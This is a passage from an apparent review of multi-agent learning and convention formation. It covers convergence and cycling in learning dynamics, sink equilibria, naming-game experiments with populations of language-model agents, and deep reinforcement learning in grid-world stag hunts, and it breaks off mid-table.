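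Milionis and colleagues prove a similar theorem for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than about 0.09 by deviating when payoffs run from 0 to 1. It holds for a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on an exact coincidence of payoffs. The theorem concerns learning rules whose resting or recurring states include all the approximate equilibria and nothing else. Most of these games still have learning rules that lead to exact equilibria.

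Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem about exact equilibria relies on a degenerate game, meaning one with a numerical coincidence that almost any change to the payoffs would remove. The theorem also relies on a demanding definition of convergence, under which a rule may not favour some equilibria on the loop over others. In every non-degenerate game, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works.

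But that rule requires an agent to compute an equilibrium before taking its first step. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computational. They propose that if some rule reached equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps took only polynomial time, then a Nash equilibrium could be computed in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt. This does not follow immediately, because the rule might need exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker result for rules with an easily computed measure of progress, and show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the full conjecture. Whether practical agents could have a rule that always converges is therefore still unknown.

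### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

If equilibria do not describe where learning ends, forecasters need another description, and Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed one based on the preference graph. Each point in the graph is a combination of the agents' actions, and an arrow leads from one point to another if a single agent can make that change and gains by it. A sink equilibrium is a set of points that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. Every game has at least one, and a computer can find them in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table.

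The stag hunt has two one-point sinks, which are its strict equilibria, while the only sink in Shapley's game is the six-pair cycle. Researchers had hoped that the sinks of any game would match the attractors of the replicator dynamics one to one. Biggar and Shames proved part of this in 2023 by showing that every attractor contains at least one sink, which means the number of attractors is finite.

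Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) refuted the rest. Their three-player counterexample uses the fact that an arrow changes only one player's action, whereas learning changes everyone's at once. In one part of the game, each player has two actions, 0 and 1. All three players earn 1 if an odd number of them choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any one player gains by switching to 1, but no arrow leads further because a second switch would return the payoff to 0. So no path of arrows leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

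If all three players instead raise their probability w of choosing action 1 together, the replicator dynamics give

dw/dt = w(1−w)(2w−1)².

This is never negative. Play that starts just above w = 0 rises to one half, and play that starts just above one half rises to 1. An attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must therefore also contain (1, 1, 1). Biggar and Papadimitriou embed this part in a larger game where the two combinations belong to different sinks, so one attractor contains both sinks. They also construct a two-player counterexample, which needs a longer chain of such paths.

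The graph still predicts a good deal. The same paper gives a simple test on the payoffs of a two-player game. In games that pass, including zero-sum and potential games, a sink corresponds exactly to an attractor. In 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that whenever a sink is a single cycle, it is an attractor of the replicator dynamics and stable under the best-response dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. The cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games can therefore be predicted from the graph's arrows alone. More generally, a repeating sequence of play is stable under one of these dynamics exactly when it is stable under the other, and a polynomial-time test can check whether it is stable.

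*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extended part of the theory to a broad family of rules that includes the replicator dynamics. Under any of these rules, no arrow leads out of the combinations of actions that a stable set contains. Conversely, a set that no arrow leaves is stable if it consists of every combination of some chosen actions for each player. Other sets that no arrow leaves may not be stable. In one three-player game, play that starts arbitrarily close to such a set drifts away from it.

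Abbadi and colleagues also give a condition on payoffs that restores stability. Their practical lesson for people who design rewards is that two sets of rewards can rank every agent's options identically and still produce different long-run behaviour. So the graph is reliable for ruling outcomes out but less so for confirming them, and forecasting the probability of each outcome takes further work.

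### How often random games cycle

Shapley's and Jordan's games might be rare curiosities. To find out how common cycles are, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, studied two-player games with random payoffs. They let players take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last action, which always leads either to a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises, or to a cycle. When the two players' payoffs are independent, their counting method gives these frequencies:

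| Actions per player | Games with at least one best-reply cycle | Games with no pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 24% | 21% |
| 10 | 61% | 33% |
| 30 | 84% | 36% |

Cycles are more common when the players' interests conflict. With ten actions, 97% of games have a cycle when the correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.7, compared with 61% when the payoffs are independent.

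Best-reply cycles also predict how often other learning rules fail to converge. Pangallo and colleagues ran six rules on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starting points each. When the games were grouped by their cycles and pure equilibria, the relative size of the cycles accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. The prediction is much weaker for a single game, and the rules often differed in whether they converged on a given game.

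Learners that fail to converge often behave in more complicated ways than cycling. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two learners with 50 actions each. Play reached a fixed point, cycled or became chaotic, depending on the payoffs and on how quickly the learners forgot. In some chaotic runs, an action's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts of heavy use. Learning was unstable when memory was long and the players' payoffs were independent, and stable when memory was short and the game was nearly zero-sum.

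Forgetting reconciles the stability of nearly zero-sum games with Pangallo and colleagues' finding about conflict. In Galla and Farmer's rule, the rate of forgetting divided by the strength with which agents favour high-scoring actions equals the exploration rate T of Q-learning. Fast forgetting therefore pulls play towards a mixture, as exploration does in rock-paper-scissors. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even when each player has only two actions.

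With more players, the order in which they move becomes important. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) reviews results showing that in large games with independent payoffs, the number of pure equilibria roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of games have none, however many players there are. If players choose best replies in a fixed order, the share of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the number of players grows. If the order is random, they almost always reach one when it exists. Many of the cycles in large games are therefore caused by the fixed order, and a little randomness in the order is enough to end them.

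These frequencies describe random payoff tables, but people design most of the games that trained agents play. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their work with Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, which led ecologists to ask what makes real ecosystems different.

### Why coordination games should settle

The best reply is that coordination problems are a special class. Abbadi and colleagues note that the strict equilibria are exactly the points that are stable and attract nearby play under the rules they study, so agents that are close to a convention stay with it. In potential games, which include the choice between two restaurants and the stag hunt, every sink is a pure equilibrium. This also holds in weakly acyclic games, where some path of arrows leads from every combination of actions to a pure equilibrium.

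Karelas and colleagues show that best-reply cycles are impossible if both players always receive the same payoff. The average number of pure equilibria is then n²/(2n−1), where n is the number of actions per player. With 30 actions this is about 15, compared with one when payoffs are independent and practically none in zero-sum games, so it is much harder to predict which equilibrium the players will settle on.

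Learning can fail to settle even in a potential game if the steps are too large, as in the chaotic congestion games described earlier. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers who choose between two roads by multiplicative weights. If the delay on each road is half the number of drivers on it and the learning rate is 1%, the equal split is stable only up to about 800 drivers. With 1,000 drivers, about 86% crowd onto one road in one round and onto the other in the next. They overshoot because they all leave the crowded road at once, and such overshooting cannot happen in the one-population stag hunt.

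Cycles can also return when the players' interests conflict only partly. In Shapley's game above, the players' payoffs have a correlation of +0.5, since both want to avoid the three pairs of actions that pay nothing. They cycle because they disagree about which of the other six pairs are best. In Jordan's game, the players cycle because each one's payoff depends on what the next player round the circle does, but the next player's payoff does not depend on what the first does.

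Such cases seem to be rare in large random games where players have some common interest. Karelas and colleagues cite a proof by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for games in which each combination of actions gives both players the same payoff with probability p and independent payoffs otherwise. For any p above zero, best replies reach a pure equilibrium with probability approaching one as the game grows. A forecaster should therefore expect convergence when agents mostly want the same thing, but should still check whether best replies can cycle.

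### What time averages rescue

Even when play cycles, its average over time may settle. In rock-paper-scissors, the logarithm of rock's share changes at a rate equal to scissors' share minus paper's. It returns to its starting value after each cycle, so the average shares of scissors and paper must be equal. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so each average share is one third, as in the equilibrium. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a class of zero-sum games whose payoffs change in response to play. In these games, the agents' average behaviour and payoffs converge to the equilibrium values of the average game.

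Average play is less useful outside zero-sum games. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that under fictitious play, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium if play follows a stable cycle of four steps, but not if the cycle is longer and the game has two players and a fully mixed equilibrium. In Shapley's game, the averages keep moving because each time a player switches actions, the run of the action just dropped makes up more than half of that player's past play.

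Drivers can also do worse than at equilibrium even when the average traffic on each road matches it. In the example with 1,000 drivers, each road carries half the traffic on average, as at equilibrium, but the average cost per driver is about 378, compared with 250 at equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the equilibrium splits traffic evenly, this cost approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible value, as traffic grows.

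Averaging helps only if the developer deploys the average strategy. Suppose that training on rock-paper-scissors stops when half the population is playing rock and a quarter is playing each of the other actions. An opponent who always plays paper then wins 0.25 per round on average, but would only break even against the population's average over a full cycle.

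## The case that shared biases choose the convention

In many coordination games the equilibria are equally good and equally safe. When two friends choose between two restaurants, neither choice is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant, the basins of attraction are the same size, and a learning rule that treats the restaurants alike cannot favour either. Some researchers think the agents' shared biases decide the outcome in such games. This idea matters most for language models, because developers often run many copies of one model, which all have the same biases.

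### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported that a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and that nearly everyone chose noon. Other places and times would have worked just as well, but these stood out, and people expected them to stand out to others. Schelling called such options focal points.

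Lewis's account of convention builds on this idea. An option can stand out because of its own features or because people have chosen it before. An accidental early success can therefore set a precedent that others follow until it becomes a convention. Lewis also thought conventions are arbitrary, in the sense that some alternative would have served about as well if everyone had followed it.

Focal points depend on what people have in common, and copies of a language model have nearly everything in common. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of language-model agents could choose any letter of the alphabet. The groups consistently settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred it from the start. The outcome is harder to predict when no option stands out.

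### The naming game

Researchers study that case with the naming game, in which a population has to agree on a name for something. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives the standard rules. Each agent keeps a list of names, which starts empty. In each step:

1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker sends a random name from its list, or takes a new one from a common pool if the list is empty.
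3. If the listener's list contains that name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If it does not, the listener adds the name.

At first the agents collect many different names. Matches then slowly make their lists more alike, until one name quickly displaces the rest. This happens even though no name has any advantage and each agent sees only its own interactions.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains why this happens even if no agent has a preference. In its model, each agent has a probability of saying each name. A speaker draws one name from its probabilities, and the listener shifts its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that name. Suppose every agent starts out equally likely to say Dog or Cat, and the first speaker happens to say Cat. The listener treats this arbitrary choice as evidence, and if α is 0.2, it becomes 60% likely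 to say Cat when it next speaks.

On average, a message leaves the population's mean probabilities unchanged, because speakers say each name with the probability they assign to it. A name's chance of winning therefore equals its average share at the start, which is one in ten if there are ten names and no preferences. The shares drift at random until everyone agrees, because the speakers' draws vary until then. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene can spread by luck alone. If speakers could send their full probabilities instead of a single name, a population that started evenly split would stay that way forever. The number of interactions needed to reach agreement grows with the square of the population size.

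### Four language models and ten letters

Ashery and colleagues tested whether language models behave like this. Each population had 24 agents, all copies of one of four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.

The prompt stated these rules and listed the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and points. It told the agent to maximise its own points but did not mention a population or identify the partner. The order of the letters changed at random every time, so agents could not coordinate by choosing the first one listed.

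Early interactions rarely succeeded. Several letters then stayed about equally popular until one took over. Every model except Llama 2, the oldest, reached consensus by population round 15. A population round has as many interactions as there are agents, so by then each agent had taken part in about 30 interactions. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did populations choosing among 26 names. Once a population had agreed, it normally kept its convention unless the researchers added agents committed to another one.

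Some letters won far more often than others, though chance alone would have given each about a tenth of the runs. The favourites differed between models. This is not very surprising for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, because single agents with no history already preferred some letters. But populations of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had favourites, even though their agents showed no significant preference in their first choices. The exact frequencies are uncertain for Llama 2 and Claude, which had only 20 and 27 runs.

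### How unbiased agents form a biased group

To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and measured how often a Llama 3.1 agent picks each letter after each possible short history. In the table below, "the letter" means M in the middle column and Q in the last. If the model treated the letters alike, the two columns would be the same.

| What the agent remembers | Picks the letter when it is M | Picks the letter when it is Q |
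|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| A match on the letter | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| A mismatch in which the partner picked the letter | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Two matches on the letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| A mismatch in which the partner picked the letter, then a match on it | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| A match on the other letter, then a mismatch in which the partner picked this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches, in which the agent picked this letter first and the other one second | 84.8% | 45.1% |

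The first choice is close to even. In the second interaction, agents almost always repeat a letter that worked and switch to their partner's letter after a failure. Across the four possible memories, they pick M an average of 48.7% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. In the third interaction, they pick M 56.3% of the time, a highly significant bias.

Nearly four fifths of the bias comes from the last row. An agent that has tried both letters and failed with both goes back to M 85% of the time if it started with M, but goes back to Q only 45% of the time if it started with Q.

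Such conflicting histories also allow the population to change. If agents always switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch, the two would trade letters, and the number of agents using each would stay the same. Those numbers can change only when agents depart from this pattern, which they do mostly when their memories conflict. Llama 3.1 also treats M and Q most differently in those cases. As M spreads, more agents succeed with it, which spreads it further.

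A test of single agents would miss the bias, because after one interaction the agents lean slightly towards the letter Q, if at all, while populations favour M.

### Small groups gamble and large groups do not

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, measured how GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B choose between two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions. It tested eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Simulated agents could then draw their choices from the resulting tables, so studying large populations took little computation.

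Individual agents' preferences did not reliably predict the behaviour of populations of 24. Some populations amplified the agents' initial preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference where the agents had none. For "her" and "his", agents based on all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but QwQ and Phi-4 populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

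The outcome became more predictable as populations grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest populations shown, and 72%, 98% and 100% in successively larger ones. Above some threshold size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

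Sampling error explains why a weak shared bias predicts the winner better in large groups than in small ones. If 8 agents choose between two equally likely names, the share choosing either one typically differs from one half by about 18 percentage points. With 800 agents the difference is about 2 points, so even a weak bias can affect the outcome. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between Dog and Cat, the winner varied from run to run among 8 agents but was consistently Cat among 800.

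The earlier argument about starting points applies here too. Every population starts with empty memories. Chance may push a small population into another basin of attraction, but a large one follows nearly the same path each time. Flint and colleagues calculated that for some pairs, consensus on the losing word would also be stable, but populations start outside its basin. For other pairs, that consensus is unstable, so even a population that began there would leave it.

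*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above the threshold the result is no longer a norm, because repeated runs cannot produce a different result. This is convincing where only one word is stable, since the population has no real alternative. Where both are stable, the losing word would have lasted if everyone had used it, so the winner still meets Lewis's condition that another convention could have served, and it is a convention even though it is predictable.

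### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the experiments by Ashery and colleagues. One was that after a successful match, the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names down to the matched name, which makes further matches on that name more likely. Agreement would then be a trivial result of the programming.

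Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. An agent that recognises a coordination game can reproduce what the literature reports, and an observer could not tell this apart from a convention that emerged through interaction. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice is best. Fewer predicted that play would converge, though many did.

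The original researchers argued in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, that sticking to a successful name can make agreement across a population harder, because different pairs first succeed with different names. When they asked models how many opponents they faced, the models always answered one, so the agents were not carrying out a remembered plan for a whole population. The researchers also stressed that a rule that treats all names alike cannot explain why some names win more often, and that the favoured names differ between models.

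Simulations by Flint and colleagues weaken the objection about lists. The agents remember their last five interactions and nothing deletes the alternatives after a match, yet nearly all populations agree.

The two sides have mostly established different things about recall. Barrie and Törnberg showed that the models know what kind of game they are playing. This knowledge could explain why agents repeat successful choices, so the habit alone is weak evidence that they behave like people. But it does not explain which name wins, because knowing how coordination games end gives no reason to prefer M to Q. The reply is strongest on this point, but it does not show that the bias is independent of training. The agents are identical and the order of the letters is random, so any consistent preference for M must come from the model itself.

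A test has to change the game to separate recall from a response to the game. Tanaka's prompts offer no reward and the agents still reach agreement, so they do not need a description of the payoffs to agree, although they might recognise a naming game without one.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, went further and rewarded agents for choosing different names. This did not reverse the finding that conventions form. If agents keep matching when it loses them points, they are following habit rather than incentives, which supports Barrie and Törnberg. But Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. A model's ability to describe a game is therefore poor evidence that it uses that knowledge when playing. A cleaner test would be to train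 two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the literature on coordination, then compare populations of agents running each model.

### The first name on the list

Bin Tareaf's study compared people with 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, using five kinds of experiment. The models resembled people mainly in how they began play. In a game about contributing to a common fund, for example, eight of eleven models matched the average human contribution in the first round, but none did in the last.

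The naming game was a partial exception. Human groups reliably form a convention in it, and ten of the twelve models did so in at least 90% of runs. The other two, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, never did. As in the earlier experiments, the game had ten names and 24 agents, each with a memory of five interactions.

Six models reached consensus within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Bin Tareaf had detailed records for five of these, and in all five the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. All the agents saw the same list in the same order, so its first entry was a focal point in Schelling's sense and they had no need to negotiate.

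Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random ordering of the names. The five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached consensus in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as it had with a fixed list. The agents do negotiate, but shared preferences shorten the process a great deal. Even Qwen2.5-7B's runs were about twice as fast as the standard naming game with simple agents, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

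Small changes to the prompt can also determine whether agents form a convention at all. When Bin Tareaf described the agents' persona in a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3's rate of forming conventions fell from 90% to zero. With a self-interested persona, Llama 3.1 8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one. A forecaster therefore needs to know the exact prompt as well as the model.

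### Networks and memory

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on networks where each had only three neighbours. They ran 432 simulations with ten letters and memories of two, five or ten interactions. Most groups were quickly using three letters or fewer, but only a minority agreed on a single letter within the first 400 interactions.

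Longer memory made agreement harder. On networks without tight clusters, the share of successful interactions at the end fell from 99.6% with a memory of two to 85.2% with a memory of ten. The agents' choices fitted fictitious play better than learning from their own rewards. They tended to pick the letter their partners had used most. With a long memory, agents that do this keep responding to choices their partners have since abandoned.

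More rival conventions survived in clustered networks. Agents within a cluster kept confirming one another's choice, while agents that linked two clusters received conflicting evidence and succeeded less often. With a memory of ten, clustered networks settled sooner than the others, after about 190 interactions compared with about 615, but into a more divided state.

The network connecting agents seems to have more effect on whether and how fast they agree than on which name they choose. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) put the simulated agents of Flint and colleagues on random networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, with 10,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every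 run if anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won 95% of runs if each agent had only four neighbours. Agreement also took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks. Random networks have few tight clusters, which may be why these populations did not split as the groups of 16 did.

The way a system pairs agents can also split the population. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, let ten agents choose among ten made-up labels. In some runs, the software paired only agents whose current preferences were similar. Under this rule, populations of Qwen2.5-32B with a memory of past interactions never reached consensus in 126 runs, although every agent had a partner in every round. They reached a lasting consensus in all comparable runs under the other pairing rules. Once groups have formed, pairing only similar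 agents prevents the interactions between disagreeing agents that would have brought the groups together.

Without memory, however, none of 45 populations ended in agreement, even with random pairing. With memory, all five models that Saab and Abdallah tested reached consensus at least briefly in every run, but Qwen2.5-14B kept losing it. This model gives too much weight to the latest evidence. When four past interactions supported one label and the latest supported another, it favoured the recent label 69% of the time, compared with 3% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

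Shared biases help less when many conventions are equally good and none stands out. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, tested this with Lewis's signalling game. A sender sees which of four objects is the target and sends a coded message, and a receiver has to identify the target. With eight possible objects and 27 possible messages, about 90 billion codes give each object its own message, and all work equally well.

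Two GPT-5.4-mini agents that could see only their last 20 interactions were right 66% of the time after 150 rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. A private notebook did not improve accuracy in late rounds when there were 27 messages, but agents with a notebook reached 87% in a version with 25 messages. The agents did not share a code just because they were copies of the same model, and how well they built one depended partly on what they could write down.

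### Populations that mix models

If agreement depends on shared biases, populations that mix different models should find it harder to agree, and some do. Saab and Abdallah combined Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B with two small older models, Yi-1.5-6B and TinyLlama. Under three of the pairing rules, including random pairing, these populations repeatedly split by model family, with eight agents using one label and two using another. Agents from the two groups met often, but Yi agents adopted a label they had just seen from another family only 1.5% to 3% of the time. Yi populations on their own coordinated well, so the failure came from combining the models.

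Newer models reach agreement more easily in mixed communities. In *KoAGE* (2026), agents had to coin a shared Korean name instead of picking one from a list. Communities that combined GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Solar Pro 4 formed a name in 97% of sessions. When each model had its own community, the rates were 100%, 100%, 96% and 79%. The test was lenient, since a name counted as formed even if only two agents reported it at the end.

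*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whose preference wins when a large, a medium and a small model from the same family are mixed, with eight agents of each. The agents chose among three meaningless strings of letters, and each model started with a memory full of its own string. The prompt mentioned neither a reward nor a goal of agreement. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the strongest model's string won most often and the weakest model's least often over 108 trials per family. When three models of similar size from different families competed, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, so none clearly dominated.

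Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model follows the majority in its own memory. An agent that has mostly seen one string may repeat it even more often than it has seen it, and larger models do this more. Such agents keep to their string for longer while the others drift towards it. If xₖ is the share of string k and wₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it, the average behaviour of the population roughly follows

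dxₖ/dt = xₖ(wₖxₖ − Σₗ wₗxₗ²).

This is the replicator equation for a coordination game in which two players who both choose string k each get a payoff of wₖ. The strings have no payoffs in the experiment, but the models' habits act like payoffs. With two strings, the boundary between the basins is at x₁ = w₂/(w₁ + w₂). The estimated strengths are 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest, so the population would settle on the larger model's string if its starting share were above 42%.

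From an even start, the equation therefore predicts that the larger model always wins. In trials with 12 agents of a larger Gemma 4 model and 12 of a smaller one, the larger model won only 67% of the time, because chance still matters in a group of 24. Minegishi and colleagues also estimated the models' strengths from the same kind of runs that those strengths are meant to explain. They leave open whether anyone could measure a model's strength separately and use it to predict the winner before the agents interact.

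## Do deep reinforcement learners follow the theory of small games?

In most of the theory so far, an agent chooses between a few actions, and a few probabilities describe its behaviour. A deep reinforcement learner is a neural network that turns what the agent sees into a move, many times per game. Hunting stag is then a skill that takes many moves, and an agent has to discover it before it can come to prefer it. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether the results for two actions also hold for these learners, mostly with stag hunts on small grids.

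### The first grid experiments

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) put two agents on a 5×5 grid with a stag and two plants. A plant was worth 1 point. If both agents stepped on the stag at once, each got 5 points, but an agent that met it alone lost g points. The stag always moved towards the nearer agent. The agents learned independently with policy gradient for 200,000 games.

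The results resembled those for two actions. Pairs ended up hunting either all the time or never, and they coordinated less when the penalty g was higher.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed what the agents valued. A prosocial agent maximises (1−α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and 3, a selfish agent does better hunting stag only if its partner does so with probability above 3/4. For a prosocial agent, this threshold falls to 3(1−α)/4, which is 3/8 if it weighs both rewards equally. If two such agents follow the gradient of their payoffs directly, the share of random starts from which both end up hunting stag rises from 12.5% to 72%. If only one of them is prosocial, it rises to 38%.

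In the two-action experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. But on the grid, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that one prosocial agent made little difference to the stag hunt. They suggest this is because the stag usually reaches the agent it is chasing while the other is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. When both are prosocial, each also has a reason to approach the stag, because that spares its partner the penalty.

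Larger groups were harder to influence. When five agents played two-action stag hunts on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would hunt, but one prosocial agent had little effect when every agent played with every other. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determined the payoff, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

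### A better equilibrium that training never found

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) uses a stag hunt that two agents play on an 8×8 grid for 100 rounds. A plant was worth 1 point, catching the stag together gave each agent 5, and stepping on the stag alone gave 0, without a penalty. Independent learners never found the stag equilibrium in 40 runs.

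Risk dominance does not explain this. Suppose the game is a single choice between stag and plants, which pays 5 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone and 1 for choosing plants. Stag is then the better action whenever the partner hunts more than 20% of the time, so it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

Untrained agents hardly ever catch the stag. As a rough estimate, suppose each agent stands on a random square in every round and the stag stays put. Each agent would then find about three plants per game, while the pair would catch the stag about once in 41 games. Early in training, plants therefore supply about 25 times as much reward as the stag, and the agents become good at gathering plants before they learn to hunt.

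Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted agents that could join a group with an existing convention, so they gave the learner a small sample of the group's behaviour. While the learner trained by policy gradient in simulation, an extra term in its objective raised the probability of the moves in the sample. When the sample contained a moderate number of moves from hunting agents, the learner often learned to hunt. Imitation alone was not enough, because the sample covered too few situations.

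The theory of basins suggests that the sample helps by changing where learning starts, without changing the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied best-response learners in games where moving closer to a convention also moves the partner's best reply closer to it. They proved that setting the learner's initial policy to match observed moves never shrinks that convention's basin, and that some observations enlarge it.

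### The penalty for hunting alone

A theorem in Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, shows how a large penalty makes stag hard to reach even with two actions. Let ε be the loss from leaving a pair of stag hunters, divided by the loss from hunting stag when the partner hunts hare. For two policy gradient learners with uniformly random starting probabilities, the chance of reaching stag is at most

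1 − 1/(1+ε)².

This bound is loose because it counts every start where at least one agent is above the threshold. The boundary for gradient ascent on probabilities, derived earlier for one set of payoffs, gives an exact value of 2ε²/(1+ε)² when ε is at most 1. Tang and colleagues used payoffs of 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and 1 when both hunt hare. If the payoff for hunting stag alone is −5, the bound is 27% of starts and the exact value is 4%. If it is −100, the bound is 2% and the exact value is 0.02%.

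They tested four payoffs for hunting stag alone, from −5 to −100, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. Over 10 runs per payoff, the agents rarely settled on hunting stag together, and they became less likely to do so as the penalty grew.

One remedy, reward randomisation, trains pairs of agents on many versions of the game with randomly drawn rewards. The designer then tests the pairs in the original game and trains the best one further there. In the two-action game, a pair trained on one random draw learns to choose stag with a probability of roughly 0.4, whatever the original penalty, so ten draws produce at least one such pair about 99% of the time.

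The method also worked on a 5×5 grid where a monster took the place of the stag. Catching the monster together gave each agent 5, an agent that met it alone lost 2, and an apple gave 2. In three runs per method, ordinary PPO missed the cooperative outcome, as did PPO with each agent given the sum of both agents' rewards. Some of the random rewards removed the penalty for meeting the monster alone and made apples worthless, and agents trained on those learned to hunt together. They kept hunting together when Tang and colleagues restored the original rewards, as the theory predicts, because agents that already hunt together start in the basin of the better equilibrium.

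### Where the reversal falls

In other experiments, agents reached the better outcome with ordinary training. In *AllenAct*, Weihs, Salvador and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt and trained agents five times at each of four penalties. The agents hunted stag when the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2, and gathered plants when it was 3.

If the game is again reduced to one choice, stag is the better action when the partner hunts it with probability above (1+g)/(5+g). This threshold is one half at g = 3, so the reversal appears to fall almost exactly where risk dominance predicts.

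The match may be a coincidence, because agents take longer to catch a stag than to reach a plant. Pairs earned 124.7 points per game at the lowest penalty and 57.0 at the highest, so hunting yielded about 2.2 times as many points as gathering, rather than five times as many. If a lone hunter met the stag as often as a hunting pair catches it, risk dominance would favour plants at any penalty above about 0.4, yet the agents still hunted at 2. The prediction therefore depends on how the forecaster reduces a game of many moves to one choice.

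A second comparison is harder to reconcile with the theory. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) used the same rewards as the monster game (5, −2 and 2) on a grid of the same size. Over five runs, agents trained against copies of themselves (self-play) caught the stag about 29 times per game and gathered about one plant. Agents trained with four other standard methods also hunted. Only agents made averse to variation in their rewards gathered plants instead.

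| Experiment | Reward for stag together, stag alone, plant | Threshold if reduced to one choice | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5, 0, 1 | 20% | Plants |
| Weihs and colleagues | 5, −0.5, 1 | 27% | Stag |
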